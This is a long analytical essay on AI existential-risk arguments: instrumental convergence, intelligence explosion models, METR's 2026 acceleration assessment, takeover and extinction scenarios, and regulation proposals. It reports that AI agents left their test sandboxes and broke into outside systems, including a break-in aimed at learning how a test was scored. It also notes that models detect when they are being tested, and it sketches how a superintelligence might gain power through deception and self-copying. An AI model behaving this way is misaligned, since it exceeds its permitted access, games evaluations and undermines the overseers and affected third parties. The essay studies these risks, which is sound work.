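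Carlsmith regards instrumental convergence as an empirical claim, so evidence from real systems can support or weaken it. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) describes one way to test it, using versions of the language model OLMo-3 from different points in its training. These versions respond to six kinds of task, each based on one of the supposed convergent goals. A second AI model scores each response from 0 to 1 for signs of instrumentally convergent reasoning, and a score above 0.5 counts as positive. If the share of positives rose after a particular stage of training, that stage would be a likely cause. But the test measures only what a model writes, and a model can write about seizing resources without trying to seize them.

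The 2026 incidents in which AI agents entered outside computer systems during tests are evidence of what agents do in practice. *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes LeCun as saying he had "zero concerns" about them. In his view, the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", and the companies had put them in "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the sealed environments where developers test software.

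The developers accept part of this. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had told its models they were in a simulation, when a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. But it judged their behaviour misaligned, because they pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems around them were real. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases it assessed. The independent evaluator METR investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents and concluded in August that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

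If LeCun is right that the agents merely followed instructions, the incidents still lend some support to the premise that agents in use will do enormous damage, because companies this careless may one day let an agent cause a much larger accident. But the incidents would not be evidence that safe agents are hard to build, since the agents' goals would not have been at fault. Anthropic's and METR's findings do suggest that safe agents are hard to build. OpenAI did not want its agents to break into another company for information about a test. The agents did so because the information would be useful, which is instrumental convergence on a small scale.

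The two readings are more similar than they sound. In 1960, Wiener worried about machines that do exactly what people ask, but in ways nobody wanted. But LeCun's account leaves out the evidence Anthropic's models discounted. A better sandbox would have prevented the break-ins, but it would not have made the models more careful.

This disagreement changes the result of Carlsmith's calculation. Suppose two readers treat the first two premises as already true. One agrees with LeCun and leaves the premise that safe agents are much harder to build at 40%, which gives an overall probability of 10%. The other raises it to 60% because of the incidents and gets 15%.

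The incidents are much weaker evidence about whether such failures would grow until humanity lost control. The agents pursued test results and information, not lasting power, and the damage was far less than a trillion dollars. Carlsmith had expected that early failures might lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements, which could be enough to prevent a catastrophe. He also thought these corrections could fail if AI improved so quickly that people had little time to learn from one accident before the next.

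## Could AI become capable enough to end humanity? The argument about intelligence

An AI with a reason to seek power would endanger humanity only if it could take that power and keep it. The pessimists' case that it could has three premises:

- Machines can become far more intelligent than people.
- They may do so quickly.
- Machines that far surpassed people could disempower or kill everyone.

Few critics reject all three. Steven Pinker disputes the argument's concept of intelligence, and David Thorstad doubts that progress could be explosive. Gary Marcus expects machines to become superintelligent eventually, but says he has never seen anyone properly explain how this would kill every human.

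### Can machines far surpass human intelligence?

The programmer Maciej Cegłowski thinks the fear of superintelligence is an idea that "eats smart people". His talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016) lists the premises behind that fear, starting with one that hardly anybody denies, that thinking minds exist. If brains can think, other physical objects presumably can too. A human brain runs on about 20 watts and has to be small enough at birth to pass through a pelvis, while a data centre has neither limit. It would be an odd coincidence if evolution had stopped at the highest intelligence that physics allows.

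This leaves open what "more intelligent" means, and Pinker's objection starts there. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) argues that an intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems and not others. He says the pessimists instead treat intelligence as a quantity that rises from animals through dull and clever people to AI, and finally to a superintelligence that knows everything. He also argues that an intelligent system can't work out facts about the world by thought alone, but has to observe and experiment.

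Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied that he needs no theory of intelligence. GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense, GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and at some point the models will surpass people. He expects progress to level off eventually, but says nobody has a good argument that it will do so just below the human level. Alexander added that mental abilities tend to go together. People who do well on one kind of mental test usually do well on others, and psychologists have found similar patterns in rats and primates. The AI models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without specific training.

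He also reviewed Pinker's record. The two had taken part in an earlier argument about GPT-3. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalled that Pinker and Marcus had been more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while Aaronson and Alexander had been more impressed by its abilities. One blunder was failing to say how many trophies are on a table after somebody puts two there and adds another. Alexander expected larger models to get this right, while Pinker guessed that they would not. GPT-4 could do it. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that AI systems could not infer that a person alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that they would improve exponentially. By October 2026, an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that had carried a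 million-dollar prize since 2000.

These results settle part of the dispute by showing that GPT-3's mistakes were not signs of a permanent limit and that one general method has produced gains across a great many tasks. Pinker could still be right that intelligence is a collection of mechanisms, but that is little reassurance if the collection keeps growing until it covers most of what people can do. Alexander's correlations don't prove that a single quantity underlies all these abilities, because companies have used more computing power and data for each new model, and this alone could have improved every ability at once. The pessimists' argument, however, hardly depends on what caused the improvement.

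The results are much weaker evidence about Pinker's other point, the need for experiments. Mathematicians can find and check proofs without a laboratory, so mathematics is the subject where that need would hold AI back least. A drug trial has to wait for patients to get better or worse, however clever its designer. A superintelligence might choose better experiments, run more of them at once and learn more from each, but it would still have to wait for some of the results. This limit affects how fast AI could gain power over the physical world more than whether it can surpass people. The pessimists' argument also requires only a machine that knows and plans much better than its opponents, not one that knows everything.

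Each gain in intelligence may also bring less benefit than the last, a subject Pinker and the writer Richard Hanania discussed by email in Hanania's *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*. The best poker player in the world, for example, wins more than a merely good one but still loses many hands, because nobody knows the next card. Some problems that matter in a struggle for power, such as guessing how a crowd or a market will react, may have the same limit, but others, such as finding a flaw in a computer program, do not.

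Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, makes the more basic objection that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence comes in amounts. Researchers have collected some 70 definitions of it, no two of which quite agree. But people can often rank things they cannot measure. A machine that does better than another at every task anyone cares about is more capable, and we don't need a unit of intelligence to say so. Brock's objection is harder to answer when somebody says that intelligence will double every year, because that does require a unit. Writers who theorize about an intelligence explosion often make claims of this kind.

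### Could it happen quickly?

The main reason to expect sudden progress is I. J. Good's "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines. But machines could keep improving without an explosion. Toby Walsh's *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) gives an example in which each generation of AI improves by half as much as the one before. If the first gain is 50% of the original intelligence, the next is 25% and the next 12.5%, so the system never reaches twice its original intelligence, however many times it improves. The philosopher David Chalmers had ruled this out by assuming that more intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next generation, as Roman Yampolskiy's *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) explains. The case for an explosion therefore depends on whether that assumption is true.

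Walsh also asked why the human level should be a threshold, an objection that the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists as "anthropocentric". The human level matters because people currently do AI research, not because anything in nature makes it special. An AI as good as those researchers could take over their work and run as thousands of copies.

A standard growth model makes the disagreement precise. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from this equation:

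$$\frac{dA}{dt}=kA^{r}$$

Here $A$ is the capability of the AI, $dA/dt$ is how fast it is improving, $k$ is a constant, and $r$ is how strongly present capability speeds up further improvement. If $r$ is 1, capability doubles at regular intervals. If $r$ is less than 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, and if it is more than 1, each takes less time. Suppose that the first doubling takes a year:

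| Value of $r$ | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time to reach 32 times the start | Time to reach about 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% longer | 11 years | 75 years |
| 1 | The same | 5 years | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 29% shorter | 2.8 years | 3.3 years |

In the last row, the equation gives infinite capability after 3.4 years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen. Something would stop the process first, but perhaps only after capability had risen enormously.

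The value of $r$ depends on two opposing effects. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and $A$ measures how efficiently the systems run. Doubling $A$ doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can support. Twice as many researchers might get only 1.6 times as much done, since some would duplicate one another's work. Each doubling also takes more work than the last, because the easy ideas run out. If the next doubling takes 1.4 times as much work, it will arrive sooner than the last did, and $r$ is about 1.2. If it takes 1.8 times as much, it will arrive later, and $r$ is about 0.8. Ord points out that this models an explosion in efficiency or labour, which is easier to define than one in intelligence. Economists can measure labour by counting researchers, so the model can be used even if Brock is right that nobody can measure minds.

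In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad gave several reasons to expect progress to level off. Good ideas become harder to find, slow steps hold up fast ones, physical limits eventually get in the way, and large gains in hardware have often produced only modest gains in what programs can do. His best-known example comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that continuing to double chip density took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Thorstad also argued that the singularity hypothesis is an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, which its supporters had not supplied.

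That figure is less damaging than it sounds, because chip density doubled about 20 times over those decades, so each doubling needed only about 15% more researchers than the one before. If the researchers had been programs running on the chips, each doubling might also have doubled their number, and the supply of researchers would have grown much faster than the need. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined such a process. AIs doing the research double the speed of computers in two years, then work twice as fast and double it again in one year, then in six months, and reach infinite speed at the end of the fourth year.

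Real chips, however, come from factories that take more than a week to build, so Thorstad's argument about slow steps is the stronger one. If AI did nine-tenths of a research project instantly and the remaining tenth took as long as before, the project would go only ten times faster. Ord calls the time needed to get from one improved AI to the next the *generation time*, and proves a related result: capability cannot become infinite on any date unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. He thinks such shrinking is very unlikely, because training a model or making a chip will always take a while.

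But the process can be unsafe even if every generation takes the same amount of time. Suppose each generation takes six months and increases the AI's capability by the square of its current level. An AI that starts at 1 goes to 2, then 6, then 42, and reaches 1,806 after two years. Ord warns that growth like this could outrun safety research and leave little time to learn from earlier failures.

### What METR found at Anthropic

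Neither side had much direct evidence until METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) supplied some. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that the models' performance on well-specified tasks was probably improving about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

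The measurement uses an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have risen on it 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or that the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so nobody knows how far it applies to messier work. Scripps News left out that qualification in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), which reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

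Outsiders also cannot check the assessment properly. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it might help competitors. METR says much of it was open to several interpretations anyway.

Still, the assessment is good evidence that AI has begun to speed up the research that produces better AI, but much weaker evidence of an explosion. If Anthropic's pace stays at twice the old rate, the next five years will bring as much progress as ten years did before. If the pace doubles every year, to 4, 8, 16 and 32 times the old rate, the same five years will bring 62 years' worth. One year of data is not enough to tell the two cases apart, because both start with a year at double speed.

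Pessimists tend to stress the second possibility. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, calculated that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds, though she calls this a "naive extrapolation" in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, draws a similar conclusion but allows that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is a real difficulty for Thorstad, though bottlenecks often become visible only when everything around them has sped up.

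Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress that is plausibly caused by AI. In an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, the company said that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models and not what it had observed in current ones. Crossing the threshold is a warning about where progress is heading and does not mean that today's models are about to take over. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low.

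Many forecasters expect slower change. The experts and superforecasters asked in spring 2026 did not expect AI to outdo nearly all professionals until around 2050. They answered before METR published its findings, so they may have changed their forecasts since. They were also predicting something broader than faster AI research. An AI could transform programming and still be a poor diplomat or judge for many years, particularly if those jobs offer few clear answers to learn from.

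*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) separates claims about the direction of AI from claims about its speed and scale. METR's evidence supports the pessimists on direction, and to some extent on speed. Whether $r$ is above or below 1 remains unknown, and $r$ may change as AI takes over more of the work. For instance, it could be above 1 while programming is the main obstacle, then fall below 1 once companies are waiting for chips and experiments.

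### Would greater intelligence be enough to win?

Slow progress would give people more time to prepare, but a superintelligence might be able to defeat them whenever it arrived. Yudkowsky and Soares make the best-known case for this in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die* quotes their claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques", everyone will die.

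Yudkowsky and Soares don't think they have to say exactly how a superintelligence would end humanity. An amateur playing the best chess program can be sure of losing without being able to predict its moves, since anyone who could predict them would play as well as it does. An Aztec soldier could not have listed the weapons on a Spanish ship, because some of them relied on knowledge that nobody in Mexico had. Similarly, a superintelligence might use technology that people have not thought of. In general terms, Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to start with what is already available. A program connected to the internet can earn or steal money, copy itself, and get people to act for it through payment, persuasion or deception, until it has machines that can act in their place.

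The chess comparison works only if the two sides start with roughly equal forces. A modern program can start without its queen and still beat most amateurs, but no program can win with only a king. Humanity would start with nearly all the resources, including power stations, factories, armies and billions of people. The Spanish conquest had causes besides superior knowledge. Cortés had tens of thousands of local allies, and smallpox killed many of the people defending the Aztec capital. Still, the conquest shows that a small force can win by recruiting its enemy's enemies, which an AI might also do.

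Pinker relies on this material advantage. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical scorecard of the exchange, summarizes his view as being that AI's need for human-made chips and electricity protects us from an apocalypse. Alexander answers that people will hand over the power themselves. If companies put AI in charge of factories, electricity grids and weapons because it does these jobs better, the machines will already control much of what they would otherwise have to seize. AI's dependence on people therefore protects us today, but that protection weakens as people automate more. How long it lasts depends partly on decisions people have not yet made, such as whether to keep some essential industries under human control.

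### From takeover to extinction

Marcus raised his objection two days after Jacob Coxon's resignation. He accepted that Coxon was well placed to report what people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe, but did not think he was well placed to predict human extinction. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) asks readers to suppose that machines are superintelligent, want to take over and cannot be unplugged. He argues that someone still has to explain how this would lead to "complete annihilation". He thinks the pessimists underestimate people and know nothing about war. In Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, Josh Marshall agrees that most insiders know little about the fields where they imagine the catastrophe happening.

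Killing everyone would be hard. People live on every inhabited continent and on thousands of islands, and some spend months in submarines or at polar stations. The 1918 influenza killed at most about 5% of humanity, and the Second World War killed about 3%. A weapon or disease that killed 99% of people would leave some 80 million survivors, many of them in hard-to-reach places.

Marcus calls Yudkowsky and Soares's book the best attempt to close this gap, but finds its account of the extinction itself unconvincing. The forum post *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* likewise criticizes the book for asserting that AI would kill everyone instead of explaining how. This is a fair criticism of the book's scenario, but the book also makes a more general argument that does not depend on a single devastating attack.

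On this argument, a superintelligence would first take control, and everyone's death would follow from what it did afterwards. It might kill people because they could build a rival superintelligence. Or it might use the land, energy and materials that people need, as builders destroy an anthill without having anything against ants. It could take as long as it liked, and the survivors would have no industry with which to fight back. The "race" ending of *AI 2027* follows this order. The AI cures diseases and ends poverty while it builds up its own industry, and kills people only when they get in its way. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) quotes this ending as an example of doomsday thinking.

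This answers Marcus's point about war, since guerrillas on a remote island could not stop machines from using up the rest of the planet. But extinction would then depend on what the machines wanted after they had won. People have driven many species to extinction by taking their habitat, but they also pay to protect pandas, and rats thrive alongside people. The Earth receives about half a billionth of the Sun's light. A machine that could collect the rest would lose very little by leaving the planet to people, so even slight concern for them might be enough to save them.

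Yudkowsky replied in 2024 that a man with 170 billion dollars will not give you 77 dollars just because it is an equally tiny part of his fortune. He has to care about you at least a little. An AI would also begin on Earth, where leaving people alone might delay its expansion. The dispute about goals includes whether a machine trained on human writing would care even that much, and greater intelligence would not make it care. A takeover could plausibly lead to extinction if the machine is wholly indifferent to people, but that is doubtful if it isn't. Yudkowsky and Soares are far more confident that extinction would follow than their argument justifies.

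### If some people survived

Marcus's objection is to claims about extinction. It applies to Coxon's statement that AI could kill everyone and to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. It has much less force against Carlsmith's calculation, which requires only that nearly all of humanity permanently lose power. Paul Christiano's estimates also put more than half of the danger in futures where most people survive for at least the first ten years.

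How bad permanent disempowerment would be depends on how the machines treated people, who might still be healthy and well fed. Carlsmith was almost sure that it would be an existential catastrophe, but somebody who values comfort more than self-government could reasonably be less worried about disempowerment, though not about extinction.

A disaster could also kill a very large number of people but leave the survivors able to rebuild. The superforecasters put the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity, about 820 million people, at 2.1%. Even at that probability, the expected toll is about 17 million deaths, roughly as many as in the First World War. A government that thought extinction impossible would still have good reason to take such a risk seriously.

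Extinction matters most to people who count future generations. For someone who cares only about people alive today, the death of everyone is about ten times as bad as the death of one person in ten. Counting everyone who would otherwise have been born makes that factor far larger, and even a very small chance of extinction can then outweigh every other danger. This reasoning requires either the step that Marcus disputes or a form of disempowerment bad enough to destroy most of the value of those future lives.

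Whether humanity could recover from a catastrophe depends on more than the number of deaths. An epidemic that terrorists started using AI would eventually end, and the survivors would still have their farms, power stations and governments. If the same number of people died because an AI had taken control of those things, the survivors might never get them back.

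## From a risk to a call for early regulation

If humanity could never recover from losing control of AI, governments would have to regulate it before that happened. People who agree about the danger still disagree about when to act. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that the whole industry should slow down now. He already feared catastrophe in 2023, but says the idea of slowing down "made little sense" then. In his view, nobody could have said what to do with the extra time, because the models were so weak that studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

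### What else has to be true

To argue from the risk to early regulation, a pessimist needs four more premises: that society cannot wait to learn from the first disaster, that law changes more slowly than AI, that competition stops companies from restraining themselves, and that people already know enough to write rules that help.

Most safety law follows accidents. In 1937 the liquid medicine Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 Americans, and the next year Congress required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. This approach works as long as somebody is left to pass the law, but an existential catastrophe would leave nobody able to do so. However, smaller accidents may come first and show the need for regulation. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without hurting anyone, and Amodei gives the incident as one of his two reasons for wanting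 to slow down. The pessimists therefore also have to argue that such warnings will come too late or that people will not act on them.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares slow-moving politicians to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who takes a day to say hello. In four years, he points out, AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the duties for makers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. ChatGPT came out in between, so legislators had to work out many of those duties halfway through the negotiations. Slow lawmaking is a reason to start early, but it also means a bad early law will take years to fix.

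The premise about competition appears in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July statement by employees of AI companies, which says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. (Its own list has 1,171 signatures, while Nolan reports more than 1,300.) Suppose two companies would both prefer a slow race to a fast one, but either would lose its customers if it slowed down by itself. Each will then go fast whatever the other does, and both will end up in the fast race. A rule that binds both would give them the slow race they prefer.

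Competition can also reward caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asked new employees to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. But he does not think this is enough to make everyone slow down. Competition can also count against regulation as well as for it, because a law in one country does not bind companies in another and could give them the lead.

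People who accept the danger disagree most about whether anyone can write useful rules yet. A law that requires AI to be aligned needs a test for alignment, and nobody has a reliable one for the systems the pessimists fear. But a government doesn't need to know how to align a superintelligence to send in inspectors, protect employees who raise concerns, or make companies report break-ins. This makes early disclosure rules much easier to argue for than early technical standards.

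### Too early to know, too late to change

The British scholar David Collingridge described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies, jobs and habits depend on it, and change has become slow and expensive. In 1900 a government could have kept its towns from depending on cars, but nobody could foresee suburbs and smog. By 1960 both were obvious, but millions of people lived where they needed a car.

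This is the Collingridge dilemma, and AI is a good example of it. In 2017 many researchers expected the most advanced AI to come from agents that learn by trial and error, as game-playing programs did. A detailed law written that year might have regulated the wrong kind of system. By 2026, some companies relied on AI for most of their programming and could hardly do without it. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people can easily correct later. This favours rules that legislators can adjust as they learn, and counts against releasing anything that nobody can take back.

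The precautionary principle holds that lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay action against serious or irreversible harm. The version that governments adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro covers only cost-effective measures. Stronger versions forbid an activity until its supporters show that it is safe. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technology, takes the stronger position. It states that developers should build powerful AI "only once we are confident" that the effects will be good and the risks manageable.

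The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids everything, including regulation, because precautions carry risks of their own. Strict testing keeps dangerous drugs off the market, but it also delays good ones, and some people die waiting. Amodei, who wants to slow AI down, mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Sunstein's objection is correct, but it does not rule out all precaution. Sunstein himself accepted special measures against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, provided that regulators consider the harms and expense of those measures.

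A rough calculation shows how the two risks compare. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that delaying AI by a year would postpone advances that could have saved a tenth of them, or 6 million people. A 0.07% chance of killing all 8.2 billion people alive would cause about the same number of expected deaths. The delay would therefore prevent more expected deaths than it caused if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.07 percentage points. By this reasoning, Amodei should favor the delay because he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, while LeCun should oppose it because he puts the whole risk below 0.01%.

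### What a year's wait is worth

A government can also wait for better evidence before deciding. Suppose it is considering a rule that companies must pass independent tests before they train larger models. Without the rule, the chance of existential catastrophe is 5%, and the rule would cut that by a fifth, to 4%. If one point is a loss as bad as a 1% chance of catastrophe, the lower risk is a gain of 1 point. The burden on companies and users is a loss of 0.4 points, so adopting the rule today is worth 0.6 points.

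Now suppose the 5% is an average of two equally likely possibilities. Either AI is dangerous and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, or it is harmless and the chance is zero. A year of research will show which is true. A government that waits will adopt the rule only if AI is dangerous, in which case it gains 2 points and loses 0.4, for a net gain of 1.6. That happens half the time, so waiting is worth 0.8 points on average. Waiting is better than acting now because the government avoids the losses from a rule that turns out to be useless.

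But the rule may work less well in a year. The catastrophe could happen first, or companies might already have trained the models that the rule was meant to stop. If the late rule removed only 15% of the risk, waiting would be worth 0.55 points, and acting now would be slightly better. In general, the government should act now if

$$p\,(s_0-s_1) > (1-q)\,C$$

Here $p$ is the average chance of catastrophe, $s_0$ and $s_1$ are the shares of that chance the rule removes if adopted now or in a year, respectively, $q$ is the chance that AI proves dangerous, and $C$ is the cost of the rule. The left side is the protection lost by waiting, and the right side is the expected savings from waiting. The formula assumes that a year is enough to learn whether AI is dangerous, and that the rule would be worth having if it is.

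| Assumptions | Act now | Wait a year | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The late rule still removes 20% of the risk | 0.6 | 0.8 | Wait |
| The late rule removes 15% | 0.6 | 0.55 | Act now |
| 15%, and the year teaches nothing | 0.6 | 0.35 | Act now |
| 15%, and the rule costs 1.2 points | −0.2 | 0.15 | Wait |
| 15%, and the average risk is 20% | 3.6 | 2.8 | Act now |
| 15%, and the average risk is 0.5% | −0.3 | 0 | No rule |

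If the rule's drawbacks amount to 0.4 points, adopting it today is worthwhile only if the risk is above 2%, so the median expert in the 2022 forecasting tournament would support it, but the median superforecaster would not. For people whose estimates are well above 2%, the exact p(doom) matters less than how much a delay would reduce protection and how much people could learn in a year.

Evidence also has to be good enough to change the decision. Suppose the year's research gives the right answer only 80% of the time. After a reassuring result, the chance of catastrophe would still be 2%, the level at which adopting the rule is just as good as not adopting it. The government would lose nothing by adopting the rule whatever the research found, so it would have no reason to wait. "Wait for more evidence" is good advice only if somebody can say which evidence would settle the matter. In 2023,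 sceptics and pessimists spent eight weeks looking for such evidence and found very little.

A law that takes effect only if tests reveal the danger avoids part of this problem. If preparing the law lowers the outcome by 0.05 points, and its full burden applies only when AI proves dangerous, the law is worth 0.75 points. That is better than acting now, and better than waiting if waiting would weaken the rule. But if the tests miss the danger one time in four, the value falls to 0.55. This is a serious weakness, since Coxon and others report that models often detect when they are being tested.

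### What the main calls asked for

| Call | Prominent supporters | Main request | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research letter, January 2015 | Hinton, Bengio, LeCun, Russell, Elon Musk | More research on making AI robust and beneficial | Musk gave $10 million for research |
| Musk's appeal, July 2017 | Musk | A regulator that first studies AI | No American AI agency |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Bengio, Russell, Musk | At least six months without training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | No leading company announced a pause |
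| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Hinton, Bengio, Amodei, Sam Altman | Making the risk a global priority | An international summit that November |
| *Science* paper, May 2024 | Bengio, Hinton | Safety research, testing, and rules that tighten as AI improves | A disclosure law in California in 2025 |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Hinton, Bengio, Russell | A conditional prohibition | No prohibition by any leading AI power |
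| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | Amodei | Inspectors inside companies and a slower pace | A voluntary accord at the White House |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six governments and ten companies at first | Shared evaluation methods and incident alerts | Too recent to tell |

The last column lists what came next, which the call did not necessarily cause.

Signing the 2015 open letter committed people to very little, because the text did not mention extinction or ask for any law. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, reports that the first signers included just over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers. Support then spread widely. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) lists as signers LeCun and Toby Walsh, who both later argued against fears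 of superintelligence, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia.

In 2017 Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, went further. He told a meeting of American state governors that AI was a rare case in which regulation had to come before the harm, because regulating afterwards would be too late. Doug Ducey, then governor of Arizona, was surprised that anyone wanted rules before people knew what they were dealing with. Musk replied that a regulator's first job would be to find out. This was a sensible answer to Collingridge's dilemma, because an agency can learn about a technology before it restricts anybody.

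The pause letter had more than 1,100 signatures when Kahn (2023) reported on it, and eventually more than 31,000. The signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium if companies refused to pause. They also wanted new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, audits, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. Critics often took the letter as a call to stop all AI research, which the organisers denied in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). In April 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, said the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, so a six-month pause might have changed little there. Musk, who had signed the letter, launched his own AI company in July.

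Two months after the pause letter, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. Because the statement proposed no policy, the heads of competing AI companies could sign it alongside Hinton and Bengio. The British government held the first international AI safety summit that November, but the prime minister had met the heads of the leading companies before the statement appeared, so nobody knows how much the statement contributed to the summit.

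*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a *Science* paper by Bengio, Hinton and 23 others, was much more specific. They wanted companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and developers to show that their systems were safe. They also proposed rules that would tighten automatically when AI passed certain milestones and relax if progress slowed, much like the conditional law in the example. They said governments should be ready to license the most dangerous systems or halt their development. California's 2025 law requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it has no automatic triggers for tightening or relaxing its rules.

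In October 2025 the demand became one for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could do it safely and "strong public buy-in". The Center for AI Safety first reported more than 50,000 signatures, and the total later passed 134,000. The signers disagreed about whether they had called for a ban. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes Russell as saying it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Another signer described it in Asia Times as a call for a global ban. In practice it would be a ban until the conditions were met. Bengio and LeCun have disagreed about the danger for years, so there might never be a broad consensus, even if the technology became safe.

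Amodei's plan of September 2026 would let development continue at a slower pace. Every leading company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, much as bank supervisors work inside banks. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes it difficult for competitors to cooperate. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify it. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

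Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Musk welcomed the plan. Karpf agreed that the race was dangerous but doubted that the industry should police itself, least of all under the guidance of the company that was winning. A little over two weeks after the essay, six companies signed an accord with President Trump that left them to police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the accord as a one-page document that calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called the document "morally binding". Amodei signed it but said that it was only "a start". In November he proposed the outline of a law that included speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, but he still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

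The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reports that the leaders of more than 20 countries also wanted binding safety measures in the same weeks. Two days later, Bengio asked the UN Security Council for a licensing system for the most advanced AI, according to Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026). At the same meeting, Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Altman wanted common standards for measuring what AI can do and a fast system for reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

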